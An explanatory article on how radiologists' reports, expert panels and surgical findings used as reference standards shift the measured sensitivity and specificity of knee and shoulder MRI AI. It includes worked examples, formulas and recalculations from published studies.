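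Team Kangaroo won and MURAD came second out of 6,299 teams, both scoring 0.960 on the part of the test set that decided the ranking. The tenth-placed team scored 0.957. It is hard to judge how good 0.960 is because RSNA released only the final adjudicated labels, so nobody outside can work out how often the two radiologists disagreed or what one of them would have scored against the final answer. Kooklan recommends that future challenges publish each reader's labels, which would take little effort.

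RSNA mentions no surgical confirmation in its launch announcement or with the results. On its page *AI Challenges*, it tells entrants that they will learn "how closely their results match the expert annotations", which is what the score measures. Other challenges can draw on evidence from outside the images. *RSNA AI Challenge Models Can Independently Interpret Mammograms* compares how well entries to an earlier competition detected invasive and noninvasive breast cancers, a distinction that pathologists make by examining tissue.

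For each finding, the 58 exams with both kinds of label show how much routine reports differ from an expert reading. Kooklan grouped the language model's reading of each report by whether the radiologist had said the finding was present, said it was absent or not mentioned it.

| Finding | Experts: present | Reported | Denied | Not mentioned | Experts: absent | Reported anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
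| ACL tear | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Medial collateral ligament tear | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Medial meniscus tear | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| Lateral meniscus tear | 23 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 5 |
| Arthritis, inner compartment | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Arthritis, outer compartment | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47 | 5 |
| Arthritis behind the kneecap | 21 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 37 | 0 |
| Effusion | 35 | 18 | 13 | 4 | 23 | 2 |
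| Synovitis (inflamed joint lining) | 27 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 31 | 3 |
| Baker's cyst (fluid behind the knee) | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| Bone contusion | 19 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 39 | 15 |
| Fracture | 18 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

The experts marked 240 findings as present, and the original radiologists had reported 166 of them, or 69%. Of the remaining 74, the radiologists had reported 44 as absent and had not mentioned 30. They also reported 44 other findings that the experts did not see.

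The gaps have different causes. Clinicians usually order a knee MRI to check the ligaments and menisci, so radiologists mention these almost every time, and the ACL labels match the experts' readings nearly perfectly. Kooklan attributes the 13 denied effusions to the original radiologists requiring more fluid than the experts did before calling it an effusion. Synovitis is hard to see without injected contrast, and radiologists mentioned it in only 14% of the training reports. The 15 extra contusions may come from the extraction step. Radiologists often describe a bruise as "marrow oedema", a term that also covers other problems, and the language model may have counted every such description as a contusion. Kooklan did not check the wording of the reports, and some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between experts.

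Kooklan's adjustment for scanner groups raised average AUC against the reports by 0.003 for every model tried, but changed average AUC against the experts by between −0.003 and +0.002. The difference is probably because radiologists at some hospitals record a finding more readily than those at others. Scanners identify hospitals, so the adjustment helped to predict what a radiologist would write.

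These shifts are tiny, and 58 exams are too few to rule out a real gain of 0.003. Kooklan calls all the comparisons with the expert labels exploratory. But the fifth-place team saw a larger effect of the same kind. When exams from one hospital appeared in both the training and the checking data, AUC rose by 0.019 against report labels but did not rise on the 58 expert-labeled exams.

Eight of the top ten teams published their methods, and seven of those gave a language model the training images as well as the reports. For the second-placed team, this raised the AUC of the training labels against the experts from 0.899 to 0.942, and for effusion from 0.806 to 0.975. All the teams tuned their labels on the same 58 exams, so part of the improvement may come from matching these particular experts' thresholds for calling a finding present.

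Better training labels did not reliably produce a better AI. Kooklan trained the same model twice, first on report labels and then on an equal mix of report labels and an image model's predictions. The mixed labels were closer to the experts' (0.927 against 0.892), but the model trained on them scored 0.872 on the hidden test, compared with 0.877 for the model trained on report labels alone. Kooklan treats that difference as too small to favour either.

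### When a second panel disagrees with the first

An expert reading also depends on which experts the researchers choose. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two expert standards and got different answers about whether an AI had helped.

Researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis twice, at least 28 days apart, once with an AI's advice and once without. The X-rays came from a public repository and already had Kellgren–Lawrence grades, by which 25 knees were normal (grade 0) and 25 had arthritis (grade 2 or higher). The researchers had trained the AI on other X-rays from the repository. They chose the 50 images so that its advice was wrong on 15, to see whether students would follow bad advice.

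A second panel, a board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents, then graded the images without seeing the repository's grades, the AI's output or each other's answers. After discussing their disagreements, the panel put 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1, which the researchers treated as indeterminate. The panel moved 14 of the 25 supposedly normal knees to grade 1 and five to grade 2 or higher. It also moved nine of the 25 knees with arthritis to grade 1.

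| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository grades | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.40) |
| Second panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that students were right more often with the AI. The benefit is clear when measured against the repository's grades. It is about half as large in percentage points when measured against the second panel, and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

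Much of the drop comes from leaving out the 23 indeterminate images. Under the repository's own grades, the odds ratio was 1.14 on the 27 images that remained, almost the same as under the panel's, and 1.37 on the 23 left out. The AI had thus appeared most useful on the knees that the second panel could not classify, where it steered students towards the repository's answer. To test the effect of the labels alone, Baltay and colleagues also kept all 50 images and counted grade 1 first as normal and then as arthritis. The odds ratios were 1.02 and 1.11, neither statistically significant.

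The second panel is no more obviously right than the first. Before their discussion, its members agreed with a kappa of only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the two-way split, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. They also graded higher on average than the repository (1.43 against 1.22), so they may just have been stricter about what counts as normal. After the discussion, the panel gave different final grades to some images that had received identical sets of initial grades. The researchers had excluded the repository's grade 1 images from the start, so every knee that the panel put in grade 1 necessarily counted as a changed label. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the result was unstable across two expert standards.

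Two secondary analyses of the 27 images still found a small benefit, including a gain of 1.5 percentage points when the researchers compared each student's answer just before and just after seeing the AI's advice. The participants were teenagers with no medical training, so radiologists might respond to the AI quite differently.

How grade 1 images were handled also changed the kind of mistake the students seemed to make. When those images were left out, every mistake students made by following wrong advice was a missed case of arthritis. When they were counted as normal, 247 of 354 such mistakes were false alarms.

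## How the same AI scores against surgery and against a radiologist

An AI's answers on the same set of knee scans can score differently against each reference standard. The size of the difference depends on how accurate each standard is, how common tears are in the sample, and how often the AI and the standard are wrong about the same knees. Given values for these, the apparent sensitivity and specificity can be calculated.

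### Unrelated errors

Suppose 600 of 2,000 knees have a torn meniscus, a prevalence of 30%. An AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The reference standard is one radiologist's reading, which has a true sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 95%. Assume for now that their errors are unrelated, so the AI is no more likely to miss a tear the radiologist missed than any other tear, and the same goes for false alarms.

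| Knees | Number | AI: tear | AI: no tear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn, radiologist reports a tear | 510 | 459 | 51 |
| Intact, radiologist reports a tear | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Torn, radiologist reports no tear | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Intact, radiologist reports no tear | 1,330 | 133 | 1,197 |

The radiologist reports a tear in 580 knees, and the AI flags 466 of them (459 torn and 7 intact), so its apparent sensitivity is 80%. The radiologist reports no tear in 1,420 knees, and the AI agrees on 1,206 of them (9 torn and 1,197 intact), so its apparent specificity is 85%. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The apparent figures are lower because they count some of its correct readings as errors: 63 of its 114 apparent misses are intact knees, and 81 of its 214 apparent false alarms are real tears.

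The same steps work for any values. Let p be the prevalence, SeA and SpA the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR those of the reference standard. Then:

Apparent sensitivity = [p × SeA × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpA) × (1 − SpR)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × SpA × SpR + p × (1 − SeA) × (1 − SeR)] / [(1 − p) × SpR + p × (1 − SeR)]

The denominator is the share of all knees that the reference standard labels torn (for sensitivity) or intact (for specificity). The numerator is the share of all knees that both the AI and the reference standard give that label, correctly or incorrectly. If the reference standard is perfect, the formulas give the AI's true sensitivity and specificity.

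### Shared errors

If the AI and the radiologist make as many of their mistakes as possible on the same knees, the 60 tears the AI misses are all among the 90 the radiologist misses, and the AI's 140 false alarms include all 70 of the radiologist's. The AI then flags every one of the 580 knees in which the radiologist reports a tear, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. Of the 1,420 knees the radiologist calls intact, the AI agrees on 1,320, or 93%.

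The AI still misses one tear in ten, but it would appear to miss none if tested against this radiologist.

To allow for shared errors, the formulas need one more term. Let c1 be the share of torn knees that the AI and the radiologist both miss, minus the share that both would miss if their errors were unrelated. Let c0 be the same difference for false alarms among intact knees. Adding p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0 to both numerators gives the apparent values. In the example, both would miss 1.5% of the tears (0.10 × 0.15) if their errors were unrelated, and they can both miss at most 10%, so c1 can be at most 0.085. Similarly, c0 can be at most 0.045.

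With half of that maximum overlap, the apparent sensitivity and specificity are 90% and 89%, very close to the true values. The radiologist's errors lower the scores, the errors shared with the AI raise them, and here the two effects nearly cancel. A researcher who sees only the scores can't tell this case from one in which the radiologist is almost always right. If the AI and the radiologist never erred on the same knee, the scores would fall to 78% and 84%.

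Prevalence also affects the scores, even though sensitivity and specificity aren't supposed to depend on it. In the next table, the AI and the radiologist stay the same and only the share of torn knees changes.

| Share of knees torn | Sensitivity / specificity, unrelated errors | Sensitivity / specificity, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% / 89% | 100% / 95% |
| 30% | 80% / 85% | 100% / 93% |
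| 60% | 87% / 75% | 100% / 89% |

When tears are rare, most of even a careful radiologist's positive readings are wrong. In 2,000 knees with a prevalence of 5%, the radiologist correctly reports 85 of the 100 tears but also reports 95 that aren't there. An AI whose errors are unrelated to the radiologist's finds no tear in most of those 95 knees, so it appears to miss about half the tears when scored against the radiologist's reading.

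### The Zurich meniscus study

These numbers are invented. Few studies publish enough data to show how much real errors overlap, but Fritz and colleagues did when they evaluated an AI for detecting meniscus tears at a Zurich hospital. They included 100 consecutive patients with knee pain (aged 14 to 74, mean 40) who had an MRI there between April 2016 and April 2018, followed by arthroscopy. They excluded patients with earlier knee surgery or scans blurred by movement. Surgeons found a torn medial meniscus in 57 patients and a torn lateral meniscus in 24. Both counts include the 12 patients who had both tears, and 31 patients had neither.

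The AI was a neural network that its developers had trained on 18,520 knee exams from many institutions, using labels from the exam reports. It used two of the five image series in each exam and gave a separate probability of a tear for each meniscus. Fritz and colleagues counted a probability above 0.5 as a tear. Two musculoskeletal radiologists, with 7 and 21 years of experience, read all the series without knowing the patients' histories or the surgical findings. Both co-wrote the study.

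| Against surgery | Medial sensitivity | Medial specificity | Lateral sensitivity | Lateral specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (7 years) | 93.0% | 90.7% | 70.8% | 94.7% |
| Reader 2 (21 years) | 96.5% | 86.1% | 66.7% | 98.7% |
| Network | 84.2% | 88.4% | 58.3% | 92.1% |

The only statistically significant difference between the network and a reader was in sensitivity for medial tears, which was higher for reader 2 (p = 0.039). The study had little power to detect differences for lateral tears because it included only 24 of them.

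Everyone found lateral tears harder to detect than medial ones. Systematic reviews that Fritz and colleagues cite show the same pattern, with pooled MRI sensitivities of 78% to 79% for lateral tears and 89% to 93% for medial tears.

### Rescoring the network against each radiologist

Fritz and colleagues scored the network only against surgical findings, but they also reported how many of each radiologist's errors the network shared. Those counts are enough to score it against each radiologist. The results below were calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

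For the lateral meniscus, reader 1 correctly reported 17 of the 24 tears and raised 4 false alarms, for a total of 21 positive readings. The network missed 10 tears in all, including the 7 that reader 1 missed and 3 of the 17 that reader 1 reported. It flagged the other 14 and repeated 1 of the 4 false alarms, so its sensitivity against reader 1 is 15/21.

Reader 1 called the other 79 lateral menisci intact, and surgery showed that 72 of them were intact and 7 were torn. The network also called those 7 intact. Five of its 6 false alarms against surgery were among the 72, so it called the remaining 67 intact. It therefore agreed with Reader 1 on 7 + 67 = 74 menisci, and its specificity against Reader 1 is 74/79.

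The last column of the next table gives the sensitivity and specificity the network would have had if its errors had been unrelated to the radiologist's.

| Meniscus and standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral, surgery | 58.3% (14/24) | 92.1% (70/76) | 0.53 | |
| Lateral, reader 1 | 71.4% (15/21) | 93.7% (74/79) | 0.66 | 49% / 88% |
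| Lateral, reader 2 | 64.7% (11/17) | 89.2% (74/83) | 0.50 | 55% / 87% |
| Medial, surgery | 84.2% (48/57) | 88.4% (38/43) | 0.72 | |
| Medial, reader 1 | 86.0% (49/57) | 90.7% (39/43) | 0.76 | 79% / 82% |
| Medial, reader 2 | 83.6% (51/61) | 94.9% (37/39) | 0.76 | 77% / 85% |

If Fritz and colleagues had used reader 1 as the reference standard instead of surgery, they would have reported a sensitivity for lateral tears 13 percentage points higher. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to reader 1's, the sensitivity would have been about 9 points lower than against surgery. The shared errors therefore changed both the direction and the size of the difference.

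The results differ between the two radiologists. Against reader 2, the network's sensitivity for lateral tears rises by 6 points, but its specificity falls by 3. Reader 2 missed eight lateral tears, and the network found three of them. Those three correct findings count as false alarms against reader 2, in addition to the six that the network raised anyway.

For the medial meniscus, the errors the network shared with the radiologists were mainly false positives. The network repeated three of reader 1's four false positives and four of reader 2's six, while unrelated errors would have produced less than one repeat with each reader. This overlap explains why the network's medial specificity is higher when scored against either radiologist than against surgery, while its sensitivity hardly changes.

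Changing the reference standard also changes how the AI compares with radiologists. The two radiologists' published kappa for the lateral meniscus, 0.741, implies that they agreed on 92 of the 100 knees and that reader 1 reported 15 of reader 2's 17 tears. Reader 1's sensitivity is therefore 88% against reader 2, compared with 71% against surgery. The network's sensitivity is 12.5 points lower than reader 1's against surgery and 23.5 points lower against reader 2. Sharing errors with radiologists raises the network's score, but it can raise another radiologist's score more.

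### Why the network and the radiologists missed the same tears

If the network's ten lateral misses were unrelated to reader 1's seven, the two would share about three misses. The probability that they would share all seven is about 1 in 2,900. The network shared five of reader 2's eight misses, which is close enough to the expected three that chance could explain it.

Fritz and colleagues think that some lateral tears were not visible on the images. If so, more training or experience would not have helped the network or the radiologists. Alternatively, the network may have learned from its report labels to overlook certain tears. The reports came from many institutions, so the network could have learned habits that radiologists share, but not reader 1's personal habits. Fritz and colleagues mention errors in those reports as a possible reason for the network's lower sensitivity.

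A radiologist could help separate these explanations by rereading the seven scans alongside the operation reports. If a tear is obvious in hindsight, missing it was a reading error, and a network trained on surgical findings might have caught it. If no tear is visible even then, the scan probably never contained evidence of one. The surgeon may also have recorded a tear where there was only fraying. The overlap counts all treat the surgical findings as correct, so when the surgeon is wrong and both readings are right, the case is counted as a shared error.

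The radiologists shared only some of the network's misses. For example, both reported a small tear in the middle of a 45-year-old man's lateral meniscus that the network missed. This case counts as an error by the network under any of the three standards.

### How much weight the Zurich counts can bear

Reader 1 and the surgeons disagreed about 11 lateral menisci. The network matched reader 1 on eight of them and the surgeons on three, so its total agreement is five knees higher with reader 1 (89) than with surgery (84). If the network were equally likely to match either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The evidence that the network agrees better with reader 1 than with the surgeons overall is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it made the same misses as reader 1.

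The sensitivities are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the network's lateral sensitivity against surgery runs from 37% to 78%, and the interval for 15/21 runs from about 48% to 89%.

The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. According to the paper, both radiologists missed five of the ten lateral tears that the network missed, but the paper's other overlap counts imply four. The recalculation doesn't use the five. However, the inter-reader kappa suggests that five is right and that the network may have shared six misses with reader 2, not five. In that case, the network's sensitivity against reader 2 would be 12/17 (71%) and its specificity 75/83 (90%). The figures for reader 1 would stay the same.

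### Complete ACL tears, where the standards nearly agree

A complete ACL tear is much easier to see on MRI, so the choice of standard matters less. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network–Based Diagnosis of Anterior Cruciate Ligament Tears*, Germann, Marbach and colleagues (2020) tested a similar network at the same Zurich hospital. The study included 512 patients who had arthroscopy there within four months of an MRI. Their scans came from 59 institutions. Surgeons found a complete tear in 234 patients. Three musculoskeletal radiologists also read every scan and counted a ligament as torn if at least 80% of its fibres were interrupted.

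Against surgery, the radiologists had sensitivities of 97.5% to 97.9% and specificities of 99.6% to 100%, and the kappa between them was 0.984. Each therefore disagreed with the surgeons about only five to seven of the 512 knees. Replacing the surgical findings with any one radiologist's reading could change the network's overall agreement with the reference standard by at most 1.4 percentage points, however the network's errors and the radiologist's overlapped. For the lateral meniscus, the limit is 11 points for reader 1 and 9 for reader 2.

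The paper's headline sensitivity and specificity for the network are 96.1% and 93.1%. But it also reports 11 missed tears and 23 false alarms, which give a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 91.7%. Its separate results for in-house and outside scans add up to the same error counts. This discrepancy is about as large as any effect the choice of reference standard could have had.

Germann and colleagues chose surgery as the reference standard to keep radiologists' misreadings out of the results. In one of their cases, surgery confirmed that more than 80% of the fibres in a 38-year-old woman's ligament were torn. The network and one radiologist classified this as a complete tear, but the other two radiologists classified it as partial, and the study counted partial tears as intact. If the reference standard had been a majority vote of the three radiologists, the network's correct answer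 would have been scored as a false positive.

Fritz and Fritz summarise another ACL study with a surgical reference, by Liu and colleagues (2019). Liu's network had a sensitivity and specificity of 96%. The radiologists scored 96% to 98% on both measures, and a resident had a specificity of 90%. Here too, an experienced radiologist's reading would have been a close substitute for the surgical findings, and a better one than the resident's.

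### Bankart lesions, where they hardly agree

A Bankart lesion is a tear in the labrum at the lower front of the shoulder socket, often caused by a dislocation. It is hard to see on a standard MRI because it is subtle and can resemble normal anatomy. MR arthrography shows it better but requires an injection into the joint. *SCOPE-MRI* (Sethi, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) presents ScopeMRI, a dataset of scans from patients who later had shoulder arthroscopy at the University of Chicago, and an AI for detecting Bankart lesions in those scans.

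*Toward Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Bankart Lesions with Deep Learning*, an earlier paper by Sethi, Reddy and colleagues (2024), explains how the team set the labels. Two shoulder surgeons and two residents used operation notes and photographs taken during surgery. All four labeled the same 20 scans and agreed on every one. Their agreement shows that they interpreted the records consistently, but not that four surgeons looking into the same shoulder would have agreed. The team accepted scans taken up to a year before surgery, so a shoulder had far more time to change between scan and operation than the three months allowed in the Zurich meniscus study.

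The researchers compared both the AI and the original radiology reports with the surgical findings.

| Test scans | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 standard MRIs | Radiology reports | 1/6 (17%) | 56/65 (86%) |
| 71 standard MRIs | AI | 5/6 (83%) | 59/65 (91%) |
| 46 MR arthrograms | Radiology reports | 14/17 (82%) | 25/29 (86%) |
| 46 MR arthrograms | AI | 16/17 (94%) | 25/29 (86%) |

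The radiology reports matched the surgical findings on 80% of the standard MRIs and 85% of the arthrograms, but the kappas calculated from the counts are 0.02 and 0.68. On standard MRI, the reports agreed with the surgeons barely more often than expected by chance. Those reports recorded a Bankart lesion in ten shoulders, and surgeons found the lesion in only one of them.

If the team had instead used the reports as the reference standard for the standard MRIs, at least four of the AI's five correct detections would have counted as false alarms, because the reports had missed those lesions. The paper doesn't give the overlap between the AI's answers and the reports, but its totals imply that they could have shared at most seven positive findings, one real lesion and six false alarms. The AI's apparent sensitivity would therefore have been somewhere between zero and 7/10, and it would have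 been higher the more of the radiologists' false alarms the AI repeated.

The contrast with complete ACL tears is clear even though six lesions are far too few to measure the AI's sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for 5/6 runs from 36% to almost 100%, and Sethi and colleagues point out that one more detected lesion would shift the figure by 16.7 points. The reports' sensitivity of 1/6 is also lower than the 52% to 55% they cite from published studies of labral tears in general. They attribute the gap partly to chance and partly to the difference between routine reports and the readings in those studies, which were often a consensus of several radiologists. A fresh expert reading would probably have been a better standard than these reports, but if it found only about half of the lesions, many of the AI's correct findings would still have been counted as errors.

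Sethi and colleagues also state that the AI was more accurate on standard MRIs (90%) than radiologists were on arthrograms (85%), but the scans came from different patients. In the standard MRI test, 8% of the shoulders had a Bankart lesion, compared with 37% in the arthrogram test. A program that always output "no lesion" would have been 92% accurate on the standard MRIs.

### Pooled results for ACL tears

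Researchers can also group published studies by reference standard and compare the averages. *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection*, the 2025 meta-analysis of ACL studies, did this for 52 AI models. The ten models tested against arthroscopy had the best pooled results, with a sensitivity of 94.2% (95% confidence interval 91.2% to 97.1%) and a specificity of 93.6% (91.1% to 96.1%). For all models, pooled sensitivity was 90.7% and pooled specificity was 91.3%. The paper describes the differences between the groups as modest and notes that the confidence intervals overlap.

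The supplement to *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* has separate analyses for studies whose reference standard came from clinicians of any kind, radiologists, orthopaedic surgeons reading the scans, or pre-labeled public datasets. These groups overlap, since radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons are also clinicians. For arthroscopy, a plain average of the nine models with complete figures in the review's main table gives the same 94.2% and 93.6% as the pooled analysis, so plain averages should give reasonable estimates for the other groups.

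Models scored against clinicians average 89.4% sensitivity and 93.6% specificity. Those scored against radiologists alone average 90.5% and 92.6%. Models scored against public datasets average 90.5% and 89.0%, but only four of them have a sensitivity in the table.

AI thus scores higher against arthroscopy than against clinicians almost entirely in sensitivity, and two inconsistencies in the review may explain most of the difference. First, the main table lists a network by Liang and colleagues, whose reference labels came from orthopaedic surgeons, with a sensitivity of 65.1% and a specificity of 92.7%, but the supplement swaps these figures. The supplement must be right, because only a sensitivity of 92.7% fits the precision and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) reported in both places. Second, the main table puts a test by Wang and colleagues on a Chinese dataset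 under radiologists, but the supplement gives its reference standard as arthroscopy.

| Plain averages, sensitivity / specificity | Arthroscopy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Main table as printed | 94.2% / 93.6% | 89.4% / 93.6% |
| Liang's figures exchanged | 94.2% / 93.6% | 91.3% / 91.7% |
| Wang's test also moved to arthroscopy | 92.9% / 92.9% | 92.1% / 92.1% |

With both changes, arthroscopy's lead in sensitivity shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.8. The second change is less certain, since either the table or the supplement could be wrong about Wang's reference standard. But a difference that depends this much on how two models are classified is weak evidence that AI scores better against surgery.

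### Why different studies cannot isolate the effect

Even a large, well-documented gap between the groups would not show the effect of the reference standard, because the studies differ in many other ways. Minamoto, Akagi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of anterior cruciate ligament tears*, used arthroscopy as their standard, as Germann and colleagues did in Zurich. But their network analyzed a single slice of each scan, cropped to the area around the ligament, and they counted partial tears as torn, whereas the Zurich study counted them as intact. Their network had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%. The difference from the Zurich results can't come from the type of reference standard, since both studies used surgery.

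Minamoto and colleagues also had ten knee surgeons and two radiologists judge the same 200 cropped images. All were scored against the same standard, and their specificities ranged from 36% to 89%. This 53-point difference between readers is many times larger than the gap between any two groups in the meta-analysis.

The patients also differ, because studies with a surgical reference include only people who had surgery. This can distort measured accuracy in either direction. According to the meta-analysis, arthroscopy may select for more obvious tears, which would raise the models' scores regardless of label quality. Fewer errors in the reference standard would also raise scores, but models would no longer get credit for mistakes they share with radiologists, which would lower them. An average across studies combines all these effects.

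Comparisons of meniscus studies have the same problem. Fritz and Fritz describe a 2021 network that had a sensitivity of 89% for medial tears and 67% for lateral tears when scored against radiologists. The Zurich network had 84% and 58% against surgery. These gaps of 5 and 9 points between two different networks are not a reliable measure of how much the reference standard changes the score. When the Zurich network is scored on the same 100 knees against its study's two radiologists instead of surgery, its sensitivity changes by +2 and −1 points for medial tears and by +13 and +6 points for lateral tears.

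To isolate the effect of the reference standard, researchers have to score the same AI on the same scans against both standards. For each finding, they need to publish only eight counts, one for each combination of the AI, the radiologist and the surgeon reporting it as present or absent. Readers could then calculate the AI's accuracy against either standard and see how many of the radiologist's apparent errors the AI repeated.

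## Estimating accuracy when no reference standard is perfect

With all eight counts, researchers can score an AI against the surgeon and against the radiologist, but they can't tell from the counts who was right about a knee when the two disagree. Researchers who fully trust neither can combine several kinds of evidence into one answer for each knee, or they can treat each knee's true state as unknown and estimate how often each test errs from how the results agree and disagree. Both approaches depend on assumptions about shared errors, and researchers often can't check those assumptions with their data.

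### Fixed rules for combining tests

A composite reference standard is a rule, set before the study, that combines the results of two or more imperfect tests into one answer. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes two basic versions. Under an "either positive" rule, a meniscus counts as torn if the surgeon or the expert reader reports a tear, while a "both positive" rule requires both to report one.

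Suppose a surgeon has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, an expert reader has 85% and 95%, and their errors are unrelated. The "either" rule misses a tear only when both miss it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of torn knees. It classifies an intact meniscus correctly only when both do, so its specificity is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. The "both" rule has a sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and a specificity of 1 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 99.9%.

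The last two columns of the table show how an AI with 90% true sensitivity and 90% true specificity would score if 30% of the knees had tears and the AI's errors were unrelated to anyone else's.

| Standard | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | AI's apparent sensitivity | AI's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery alone | 90% | 98% | 86% | 87% |
| Expert reading alone | 85% | 95% | 80% | 85% |
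| Either positive | 98.5% | 93.1% | 79% | 89% |
| Both positive | 76.5% | 99.9% | 90% | 83% |

Neither rule gives the correct value for both sensitivity and specificity. Nearly every tear under the "both" rule is real, so the AI's sensitivity comes out correctly, but the rule also labels almost a quarter of the real tears as intact. When the AI detects those tears, its correct detections count as false alarms, which lowers its measured specificity. The "either" rule gives the correct specificity but labels some intact cases as torn, so the AI's correct negatives count as missed tears and its measured sensitivity is too low.

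In practice, knees on which the surgeon and the reader disagree are probably harder than average, so leaving them out would make an AI look better than it is. In this example, leaving them out drops 11% of the knees and gives a sensitivity of 90%, from the knees both call torn, and a specificity of 89%, from the knees both call intact. The method works here only because the invented AI is equally likely to detect every tear.

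Naaktgeboren and colleagues reserve the term "composite" for designs in which every patient is meant to have the same tests. They note that under an "either" rule, a positive first test makes the second unnecessary. In knee studies, however, patients with a negative reading would still need surgery, and surgeons seldom operate on them. Under a "both" rule, only patients with a positive reading need surgery, which is much closer to ordinary practice, but every tear the reader misses is counted as an intact meniscus.

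Follow-up is awkward to include in a composite standard. A study could count a meniscus as torn if at least two of three things happened: the surgeon reported a tear, the expert reported one, or the knee locked during the next year. But once a surgeon has trimmed a tear, a year without locking is no evidence that the meniscus was intact. Cancer researchers often use differential verification instead. They use tissue analysis for positive scans and two years of follow-up for negative ones, as *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (2024) explains for mammography.

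Adding more tests to an "either" rule can make it worse. A third test as good as the expert reader, again with unrelated errors, would raise the rule's sensitivity from 98.5% to 99.8% but cut its specificity from 93.1% to 88.4%. The AI's apparent sensitivity would fall from 79% to 73%. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) works out the algebra of the "either" rule. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) adds that the estimates change with prevalence, so they may not be comparable between studies. For example, with two tests and only 5% of knees torn, the same AI's apparent sensitivity would be 44%.

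A second test helps only if it catches some of the first one's mistakes. If the expert reader missed every tear that the surgeon missed, the "either" rule's sensitivity would be 90%, no better than surgery alone.

The AI must not be one of the tests in an "either" rule, because every knee it flagged would then count as torn by definition, and its specificity would be 100% however many false alarms it raised. Researchers do sometimes include their index tests in the reference standard. *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2* (2025), a study of blood tests for a parasitic infection, counted a patient with negative microscopy as infected if at least two of the three index tests were positive.

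### Panels that weigh all the evidence

A panel of two or more experts uses judgement instead of a fixed rule. They review what is known about a patient, which for a knee might include the scan, the examination, the operation report and a video of the arthroscopy. They can notice that the surgeon never looked behind the medial meniscus and give less weight to the word "intact" in the report. A fixed rule can't do that unless somebody foresaw the problem. But a different panel might decide differently, and outsiders can't recompute a panel's answer as they can a rule's.

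*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 318 studies that used expert panels, 31% of which tested software such as AI. In 33% of the studies, the experts judged each patient independently, and the researchers either combined their answers, for example by majority vote, or excluded patients on whom the experts disagreed. In 27%, the experts discussed every patient. In 11%, they discussed only the patients they disagreed about, and in 8%, another expert settled disagreements. In about a fifth, the reviewers could not tell how the panel reached its decisions.

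The panel had access to the index test's result in 18% of the studies. This can inflate the test's measured accuracy, a problem researchers call incorporation bias. Suppose an AI is wrong about ten of 100 knees, and a panel that doesn't know the AI's output gets all 100 right. The AI scores 90%. If the panel sees the output and accepts the AI's wrong answer on four of the ten knees, the AI scores 94%, although it hasn't changed and the panel has become less accurate.

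Hiding the AI's output from the panel may not be enough once a hospital uses the AI in daily work. The radiologist may have written the report with the AI's help, and the surgeon may have read that report, so the AI's errors can reach the panel through both the radiologist's report and the surgeon's findings. Researchers can avoid the first route by giving the panel the images without the report.

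Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, found two studies, out of 81, with a design that measures how the index test's result affects the panel's diagnoses. The panel made a diagnosis without the result, then made another with it. Researchers can score the test against the first diagnoses, then compare them with the second to count how many the result changed.

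*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, used six experts in two panels. Twenty patients went to both panels so that the researchers could measure how well the panels agreed. The only index test results the panels saw were from tympanometry, a pressure test of the eardrum, because clinics already use it widely. This makes the panels' diagnoses more realistic but leaves the study's estimate of tympanometry's accuracy open to incorporation bias.

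### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis needs no reference standard. It treats each knee's true state as a hidden, or latent, variable. Researchers then search for the share of torn knees and each test's error rates that best reproduce how often each combination of test results occurs.

In 1980, Hui and Walter introduced the best-known design, which uses two tests in two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, one of many veterinary studies that use it, sets out the equations. If an AI and a radiologist read the same scans at one clinic, the share of knees in which both report a tear is the share that are torn and detected by both plus the share that are intact but in which both wrongly report a tear. This sum is the numerator of the earlier formula for apparent sensitivity. Similar equations give the shares in which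 only the AI, only the radiologist, or neither reports a tear.

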